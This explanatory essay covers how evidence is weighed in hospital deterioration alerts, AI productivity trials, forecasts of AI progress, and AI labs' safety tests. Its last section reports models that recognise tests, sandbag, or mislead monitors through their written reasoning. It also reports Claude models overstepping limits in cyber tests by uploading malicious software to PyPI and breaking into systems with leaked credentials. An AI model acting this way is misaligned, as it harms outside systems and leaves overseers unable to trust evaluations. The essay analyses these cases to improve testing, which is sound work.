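The score omits some information. A patient with 20 breaths a minute, 96% oxygen, a blood pressure of 111, a pulse of 90 and a temperature of 38.0°C scores 0, and may wait 12 hours for the next check. If each value were one step worse, the total would be 6. The score also leaves out pain, skin colour and a nurse's impression that the patient was brighter yesterday. Under the college's guidance, staff should therefore seek an urgent review of any patient who worries them, whatever the score.

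### When the criteria are met and nobody calls

When a patient meets the criteria for urgent help and nobody requests it, clinicians call it failure to escalate. If staff noticed the signs, they dismissed a warning, but sometimes nobody has added up the patient's score.

The MERIT trial (Hillman et al., 2005) measured how often this happened. The researchers randomly chose 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce medical emergency teams, whose members have intensive care skills and come to the ward before a patient's heart stops. The other 11 kept their usual cardiac arrest teams. Staff could call the new teams for any one of several signs, such as a pulse above 140, or because they were seriously worried about a patient.

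*Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, a later analysis of the trial, describes two months of baseline measurement, four months of training and six months with the teams in operation. The researchers counted cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths on general wards. In the hospitals with the new teams, 5.31 patients per 1,000 admissions had such events, compared with 5.86 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell from baseline across both groups combined.

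However, staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The trial therefore does not show how well the teams would have done if staff had called them whenever a patient met the criteria.

*Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* studied one hospital where the teams did seem to help, and it offers further reasons for the trial's result. MERIT had too few hospitals, and they varied too much, for it to detect a modest benefit. Its emergency teams also received only 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 48.7 per 1,000 patients in the single-hospital study, where staff had been prepared over 12 months. But the call rates are not directly comparable, because the single-hospital study covered only major surgery patients, who probably need emergency help more often than the average patient.

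### A weak alert in hundreds of hospitals

An automatic alert removes one reason staff fail to escalate, because nobody has to add up the points. But it can also give staff good reason to stop responding. In 2018 the health-records company Epic released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model had an AUC of 0.63, caught 33% of sepsis cases and was right in 12% of its alerts, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

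The model flagged 18% of all hospital stays, and an alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by only about 1.9. Hospitals also wanted to know how many cases the alert would add to those staff already caught. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, about one for every 38 patients it flagged.

One of the model's inputs was whether doctors had ordered antibiotics, so it could score a patient as high-risk because a doctor already suspected an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the success rate at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. Such an alert is partly based on the staff's own judgement, so it is not an independent second opinion.

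The same article reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, though some may have treated the patient without acknowledging the alert on the computer. The Michigan result also did not hold everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

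Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. To compare sites, the researchers set each alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The likelihood ratios in this table follow from their figures:

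| Health system | Alert threshold (0–100) | Visits with sepsis | Alerts that were correct | Approximate likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 13% | 3.5 |
| Oregon | 29 | 6.4% | 26% | 5 |
| Emory | 37 | 3.5% | 25% | 10 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 20% | 15 |

An alert at MetroHealth was thus evidence about four times as strong as an alert at Michigan, even though Epic's model had been tuned to each site's patients. A hospital that used another hospital's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

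In the cases the model caught, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or relevant tests. These figures somewhat overstate its performance, because the study left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases depending on the site. The study also did not test whether the alerts improved survival. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

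A simpler score can outperform a more complex one. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Edelson and colleagues compared six scores for general deterioration in one US health system. A machine-learning score called eCART did best, with an AUC of 0.895, but NEWS2 came second at 0.831, ahead of Epic's deterioration index at 0.808. Some of the researchers had helped develop eCART, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence for its lead.

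### Does a fast response to an alert save lives?

TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, got much more attention from staff. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS gave 31,591 alerts over 469,419 hospital visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and did so within three hours for 73%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

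The developers had worked closely with nurses and doctors. At their request, the version at one hospital sent an alert only after a sign of organ damage. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* considers this cooperation a major reason for the system's success. Staff may also have responded more often because more of the alerts were right.

In 2022 Adams and colleagues published a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert no one confirmed in that time. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

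The researchers did not assign patients to a fast or slow response, so something else may have caused the difference. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* explains that a patient whose alert waited more than three hours may have had an overstretched care team, which would have worsened the outcome even without an alert. Clinicians may also confirm sepsis faster when the symptoms are typical, and those patients may be easier to treat. Statistical adjustment can remove such differences only if they are in the records.

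The study also had no comparison group of hospitals without TREWS. It supports responding promptly to a good alert, but it cannot show how many patients would have died without the system.

### How good is a worried nurse or doctor?

Nurses often recognise that a patient is getting worse before the routine measurements show it. In *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (2015), Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues reviewed 18 studies to find out what makes nurses worry about a patient. They collected 37 signs and grouped them into ten indicators, including agitation, pain, changes in breathing and failure to recover as expected. Nurses worried both with and without changes in the patient's vital signs.

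Much of this intuition is therefore based on signs a nurse can see and name. Ward nurses also meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions fairly well, because they see many patients and usually learn within a day or two who became seriously ill. But we can't learn from a list of signs how often worried nurses are right.

Van den Bruel and colleagues measured doctors' intuition directly in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012), a study of 3,890 children seen in primary care in Flanders, Belgium. The doctors examined each child, judged how severe the illness was, and separately recorded whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong.

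They judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill. Six of these later went into hospital with a serious infection. The results divide as follows:

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor felt something was wrong | 2 | 44 |
| Doctor had no such feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

The doctors had this feeling about one-third of the children with a serious infection and 1.3% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 25. That is much stronger evidence than an alert from either version of the Epic model, although the tasks were different. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of roughly 8 to 82, because it depends on two seriously ill children.

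The absence of unease was much weaker evidence than its presence. Doctors felt no unease about four of the six seriously ill children, so its absence had a likelihood ratio of about 0.68 and reduced the odds of a serious infection by only about a third. A doctor could reasonably act on unease about a child who seemed well on examination, but would be wrong to discount a worrying measurement because they felt no unease.

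If the doctors had acted on every such feeling, they would have investigated 46 more children to catch two serious infections. By the cost rule for warnings, this is worthwhile if missing a serious infection is at least 22 times as bad as investigating a child needlessly. If investigating means only a second look or a phone call the next morning, most people would probably say that a missed infection is that much worse.

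Doctors' gut feelings were most strongly linked to a parent's concern that this illness was different from the child's earlier ones. Some of what felt like the doctor's own intuition may have come from the parent, who knew the child better.

### Turning nurses' concern into a score

CONCERN, a system developed by researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere, makes nurses' worry visible to the rest of the care team. Nurses who are concerned about a patient tend to check on them more often and write extra comments in the records. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, colleagues rarely look at these comments. On a paper chart, nurses could circle a worrying value in red.

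The system uses machine learning to find patterns in this record-keeping that predict deterioration. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* says the model considers how often and when nurses assess a patient, and updates the risk score hourly. A nurse who takes an extra blood pressure reading in the middle of the night can raise a patient's score even if the pressure is normal.

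In a trial published in 2025, Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two US health systems to use the CONCERN score or continue with usual care, and followed 60,893 hospital stays. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN, compared with 0.95% in the others. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower, and patients also went home sooner.

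Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%. The system may have prompted staff to move patients earlier, while treatment could still help. Liu, who reviewed the trial for other physicians, was enthusiastic but advised hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before adopting such a system.

Because the trial randomly assigned units to use CONCERN, it is much stronger evidence of a benefit than the TREWS comparison. The result also fits Meehl's view that human impressions can be useful inputs to a formula. But the trial compared the score with usual care, not with asking nurses every few hours whether they were worried, so a simpler method might achieve some of the same benefit. The score also depends on nurses having time to make extra checks when they are concerned. If a short-staffed ward stopped making those checks, its patients' scores could fall while the danger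 was rising.

### Letting patients and families call

In 2021, 13-year-old Martha Mills developed sepsis in an English hospital after she injured her pancreas in a fall from her bike. Staff did not respond when her family said she was getting worse, and she died. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026).

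Under Martha's Rule, staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Patients, relatives and staff can also call for a rapid review by a different team if they think no one is responding to a patient's decline. A junior nurse can therefore get a patient reviewed even if a senior colleague dismisses the concern. Many staff told a recent review of maternity care in Nottingham that senior clinicians and managers had silenced them when they raised safety concerns.

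NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) covers the first 19 months:

| Who called | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| **Total** | **13,481** | **32%** |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer (for example, to intensive care or a specialist ward) and 1,930 led to another change in treatment. Most of the other calls were still about a real problem, such as late medication or poor communication, and only 1,014 were about something non-clinical.

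From June 2025, hospitals also reported whether the patient's early-warning score would have triggered a review anyway. For 2,255 patients with acute deterioration, they had a score from before the call. In 1,816 cases (81%) that score was too low to trigger a review, yet 69% of those calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment.

The calls disproportionately involve patients with low scores, because when a score is high, staff usually arrange a review in the normal way and the family has no reason to call. The figures therefore do not show that the score misses four out of five deteriorating patients, and NHS England warns against using them to compare methods of escalation. They do show that the reviewing team decided to change the treatment of many patients with low scores.

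In the other 439 cases, the score was already high enough to trigger a review, but someone still called. Of these calls, 82% led to a transfer or a change in treatment. In some cases, staff had probably failed to escalate until a relative or colleague called, though in others a review may already have been under way.

Use of Martha's Rule has grown quickly. Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls by the end of July 2026, including a record 1,678 that month. According to NHS England's *Martha's Rule*, NHS trusts must have all three parts of the rule in place by 31 March 2027. Emergency departments have until March 2028.

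### What it costs to let either one trigger a review

With NEWS2 and Martha's Rule together, either a high score or a worried person is enough to start a review. A worried family can start one even if the score is 0, and a score of 6 requires one even if the patient looks fine to the nurse. The evidence on gut feeling supports this arrangement, since unease was much more informative to doctors than calm.

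Clinical judgement still has a large role, but only after someone has examined the patient. The reviewing team can decide that nothing needs to change, as it did in 42% of the calls about acute deterioration. The design is practical because the first response is only a review, which even weak evidence, such as a relative's anxiety, can justify.

A second trigger always adds false alarms, so it is worth adding only if it catches enough patients that the first one misses. Its overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will. The first Epic model caught a third of sepsis cases, but staff were already treating most of those patients. A relative may be wrong more often than a doctor and still catch cases the doctor misses, because the relative knows how the patient normally behaves.

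The number of extra calls has been manageable so far. In March 2026, 216 hospital sites reported 1,180 calls, about five or six per site. England has about 1.5 million hospital admissions a month, so this was less than one call per 1,000 admissions. Seven NHS trusts that tried the rule in emergency departments received 69 calls between September 2025 and March 2026 and needed no extra clinical staff.

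Over the whole 19 months, there were 5.4 calls for each transfer or change in treatment for acute deterioration. Assuming that none of those transfers or changes would have happened without the call, and that the other calls achieved nothing, the calls were worthwhile if missing one such patient is at least 4.4 times as bad as a needless review. The first assumption overstates the benefit of the calls, and the second understates it. Nobody yet knows how many lives the calls save, and a three-year national research programme on how hospitals use the rule began only in July 2026.

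The call rate is low partly because Martha's Rule is a second line of defence, which people use when they feel the normal route has failed. A hospital that invited a call about every worry would get many more. Each call takes clinicians away from other patients, and if too few calls turn out to be urgent, the responders could develop alarm fatigue.

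## How well do people sense what AI can do?

People are fairly good at describing what an AI model got right or wrong on a task they watched, but much worse at estimating how much it speeds up their work or what it will be able to do next year. A ward nurse usually learns within a day or two whether a worry about a patient was justified, but people who use AI seldom get such feedback because they can't see how the same job would have gone without it.

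### A trial with experienced programmers

In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared programmers' impressions of AI with the time their work actually took (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had contributed for an average of five years to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve.

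Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and logged their own time.

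Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting savings of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI, and the researchers used these predictions to correct for the AI tasks being slightly harder. But the developers misjudged the difference AI made. They did each task only once, so they couldn't compare how long it took with AI and without it. Despite their experience, they lacked the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for trustworthy intuition. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which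 may have made it feel quicker, though the trial did not test this.

The trial was small, and the true slowdown could have been from 2% to 39%. Even if it was only 2%, the developers' estimate was off by 22 percentage points, so the trial is stronger evidence that they misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down. The setting also limited how much AI could help, because the developers knew their code very well and the projects averaged more than a million lines. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slowed down programmers in general, and the models they tested are long out of date.

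### When the measurement got worse too

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Period | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
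| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later results suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which the toss had ruled out AI. Some now ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

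METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, because the people and tasks missing from its data were the ones that stood to gain most from AI. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most. They may well be able to, since the first trial showed only that they misjudged AI's average effect. A manager who cited the 19% slowdown in 2026 to dismiss programmers' enthusiasm would therefore have been relying on an outdated measurement, and would probably have been wrong.

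### What 349 workers said

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of respondents' work were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

Both answers could be accurate. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and writing pieces of code, which take five. AI then cuts the time for a piece of code to one hour, and the engineer starts to produce more code. There are three correct answers to how much AI helps:

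- *1.7 times*, measured on the old mix of work. It took eight hours and would now take 4.8.
- *3 times*, measured on the new mix. The four documents and four pieces of code that now fill a day would once have taken 24 hours.
- *2.2 times*, measured by value, if the engineer needs both kinds of work and neither can fully replace the other.

When people are asked how much AI speeds up their work, they probably think of the tasks they do now, including some they wouldn't have bothered with before AI. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, and truthfully report a huge time saving even though the project hardly needed the dashboard.

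METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to discount their impressions, or they may now discount them too much. Their work may also suit AI less well. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation but can't confirm it from the survey. METR examined seven people who had reported a gain in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

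The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have had unusual views about AI. METR suggests that AI companies should ask about value, which it expects to be more informative than the questions about speed in surveys such as Anthropic's.

Counting output avoids self-reports but has its own problems. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the growth in code at Anthropic to estimate that AI had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate, which would be too high if AI writes more lines of code than people do for the same job.

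### Forecasts that were too low

People who forecast AI progress have often underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 of the best general forecasters. The institute asked them when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and most expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

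This mistake affected their view of the danger. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level on the test. Anyone who kept using 0.3% because such a model still seemed years away would have underestimated the risk fivefold, by the experts' own estimates.

An earlier tournament had a similar outcome. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts and others superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI went on to achieve, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance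 to one of those results, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025.

The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

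More recent forecasts have become outdated just as quickly. Late in 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out in a comment below the article that the set contained only 15 problems, so the result depended on five correct answers.

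The panel raised its expectations in 2026, but AI progress nearly exceeded them again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question about the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

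People may misjudge what AI can do partly because they judge a task's difficulty by how hard they would find it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland warns that a problem people find extremely hard might be relatively easy for a machine with enormous computing power. He gave a 40% chance that AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by 2030, and thought he was more likely to have underestimated progress than overestimated it. The panel's median forecast was about 20%, though some panellists may have forecast lower because the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication.

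### Forecasts that were too high

Biologists who underestimate AI on a written test may still overestimate how much it helps someone in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt the kinds of laboratory work involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet with AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three core tasks:

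| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was small enough to be due to chance. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, but their ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard the basic techniques are for a beginner, which would explain why their forecasts for the group without AI were also far too high.

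One group can make both kinds of error in the same year. Epoch AI, a research group, examined predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
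| Repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, also predicted too much progress at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. But by November, METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and calculated that it was five months ahead of their scenario.

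### Why a fixed correction fails

Many forecasts of AI progress were too low, which is some reason to raise them, but the right correction depends on who made the forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, so Todd suggests assuming that whatever they expect in six months will take six to 18 months.

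Even this correction depends on who is speaking, and its upper end is three times its lower end. Raising every forecast would also have made the predictions about novices in the laboratory and about software repairs less accurate. The two virology results fit a more careful rule, which might be that people expect too little of AI on tests and too much in practical use. But the people in Epoch AI's analysis overestimated AI's performance on one software test and expected only about half the actual revenue from customers.

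The programmers' error can't be used as a standard discount either. In early 2025 their estimate was 39 percentage points too favourable to AI, but the tools, the work and the people have changed since then, and METR's second trial was too unreliable to show whether the gap had grown, shrunk or closed. If someone says in 2026 that AI makes them three times as fast, which is a 67% saving in time, subtracting 39 points to get a 28% saving, or about 1.4 times as fast, would not be justified.

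### Questions people can answer

People's reports about AI are most useful when they describe specific events. Most developers in the 2025 trial said they had to make major changes to the code AI wrote, and the records show that they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also said AI helped less where they knew the project well, and it did slow them down more on familiar tasks. The researchers caution that these comparisons involve few tasks, but in both cases the developers' descriptions fit the data much better than their overall estimate did.

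An observed failure is good evidence that a model is unreliable, but weaker evidence that it lacks an ability, because the same model might succeed with different tools or instructions. Becker and colleagues had early evidence of this from some of the projects in their trial. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked as an autonomous agent, it could often write the core of a solution correctly, though it usually left out documentation or important tests. A developer whom the same model had slowed down could easily have missed this ability. A single success that testers can reproduce, however, shows that an ability exists.

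A company also can't solve the problem by adopting its best forecasters' view of catastrophic risk. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and the probability they gave to a catastrophe by 2100.

A lab can still learn a lot from its staff if it asks what they have observed. An engineer who reports that a model got around a file restriction gives the testers something to reproduce. If the engineer says instead that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous, the testers should ask what the model tried to do, which tools it had and how many attempts it made.

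## What do AI labs' tests measure, and how do they misread?

AI labs' tests record what a model does on chosen tasks, and the labs then infer how dangerous it could be elsewhere. Most of the errors in that inference make a model look safer than it is. A result that shows no danger is therefore usually weaker evidence than a warning from the same test, although a warning can also be weakened if the answers have leaked or the test has become too easy.

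### The main instruments

In an automated capability test, a model attempts a set of tasks, and software or another model marks the results. For example, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could design RNA sequences and predict which altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would still package DNA. A high score means the model can do tasks like these, but a model that scores low might still succeed under different conditions.

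Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people by giving it to some participants but not others and comparing what the two groups achieve. These trials are closer to the real hazard than a written test, but they can take weeks, and newer models may be out by the time they end. The trial of 153 novices in a laboratory found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written of "concerning results in bio uplift trials" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Both may be right, since newer models may help more and the trials may have involved different people and tasks.

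METR estimates the length of task a model can complete by timing skilled people on a range of tasks, running the model on the same tasks, and finding the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) used such estimates for four Claude models when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026), the length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every three months on data from 2025 alone. Over the next year, the first trend implies tasks about 3 times as long and the second 16 times as long. METR warns against relying on trends from such short periods.

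Alignment audits examine what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Testers give the model chances to deceive people, break rules or cause damage, and look for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. They also read its written reasoning and study its internal activity. OpenAI has simulated a model's use to try to predict how often it will misbehave after release. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and that the method could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

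Labs also monitor how their own staff and AI agents use the models. Some monitors can block an action as it happens, while others search the records afterwards. Monitoring covers real work, but a model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it.

A composite index combines many test scores into one number, usually by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability. Anthropic uses its index partly to judge whether AI is speeding up its own research. An index can keep rising after some of its tests have saturated, but fewer tests remain to tell the best models apart. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored about 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5, with wide error bars, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

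### One biology test, from task to threshold

Claude Mythos 5.1's results on the two long virology tasks show how much judgement is needed to interpret a score against a threshold. Each task requires the model to work through an extended virology problem, which is harder than answering separate questions. Both scores passed Anthropic's 0.80 threshold, one by only 0.01. The threshold is a useful convention, but the danger does not increase suddenly when a score passes it.

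The weapons threshold concerns how much a model could help people with basic training, but the virology tasks don't involve a novice, a laboratory or a weapon. To judge whether a model has reached the threshold, Anthropic also considers uplift trials, attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model, and assessments by other organisations. The Responsible Scaling Officer then decides what the evidence means for the company's risk assessment.

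In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) said it was not fully certain whether the model had crossed this threshold. The evidence suggested that the model could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic therefore treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold and applied protections, including classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests). A company that already has these protections loses little by acting on an uncertain warning.

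The decision was harder for a second threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not meet it because the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had also changed the threshold from models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic accepts that its models may give such attackers significant help, so Mythos 5 might have met the old threshold on the same evidence.

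### Faults that hide a hazard

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best through good instructions, suitable tools and enough attempts. If testers do this badly, the model scores below its true ability. A low score may then be falsely reassuring, but a high score still shows that the model can do the task.

Safeguards can have the same effect. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers that pass cybersecurity requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing attack code, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score is a good measure of what an ordinary user can do with the model, but not of what a thief could do with a stolen copy. For similar reasons, Anthropic gives some outside testers versions that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

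Evaluation awareness can also make a reassuring result misleading, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere or deliberately do badly on a dangerous task. Anthropic found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, and the model did not always mention it in its reasoning. Testers who count only the times a model writes that it is being tested will therefore miss some cases.

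Even a model that does its best in every test may meet a situation the tests left out. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the models online.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

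Anthropic has since built such an exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly in about 30%. The audits may have been accurate about the situations they covered, but passing them was weak evidence of how a model would behave in this exercise.

### Faults that weaken a warning

If the answers to a capability test leak into a model's training data, the model may score well from memory, so a high score is weaker evidence of a dangerous ability. A leak in an alignment audit can make a model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned to behave well in the scenarios it has seen and not in others. The Next Web reports that some of Anthropic's evaluations had leaked into training data, and that a system for keeping such material out had failed repeatedly. These problems came up when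 Claude, at Anthropic's request, reviewed the company's misalignment assessment.

Saturation makes warnings less informative because nearly every new model triggers them, whether or not it is dangerous. It can also give false reassurance. When two models both score near the maximum, staff may conclude that the new one is no more capable than the last, even though the test could not have shown a difference. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its clearest tests of AI research ability had saturated and no longer registered improvements.

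The table shows how three of these faults would affect the invented lab's capability test, with a base rate of 2%. The flagging rates are also invented.

| State of the test | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Probability of danger after a warning | Probability of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working well | 80% | 10% | 14% | 0.45% |
| Weak elicitation | 40% | 5% | 14% | 1.3% |
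| Leaked answers | 90% | 40% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Saturated | 99% | 90% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

With weak elicitation, a warning is as strong as before, but the probability that a model is dangerous despite a clean result nearly triples. Leaked answers bring the probability of danger after a warning to just below 4.8%, the level at which the lab should delay a release. A warning from the saturated test gives the lab almost no information. A clean result from it would be very reassuring, but only about one model in ten would get one.

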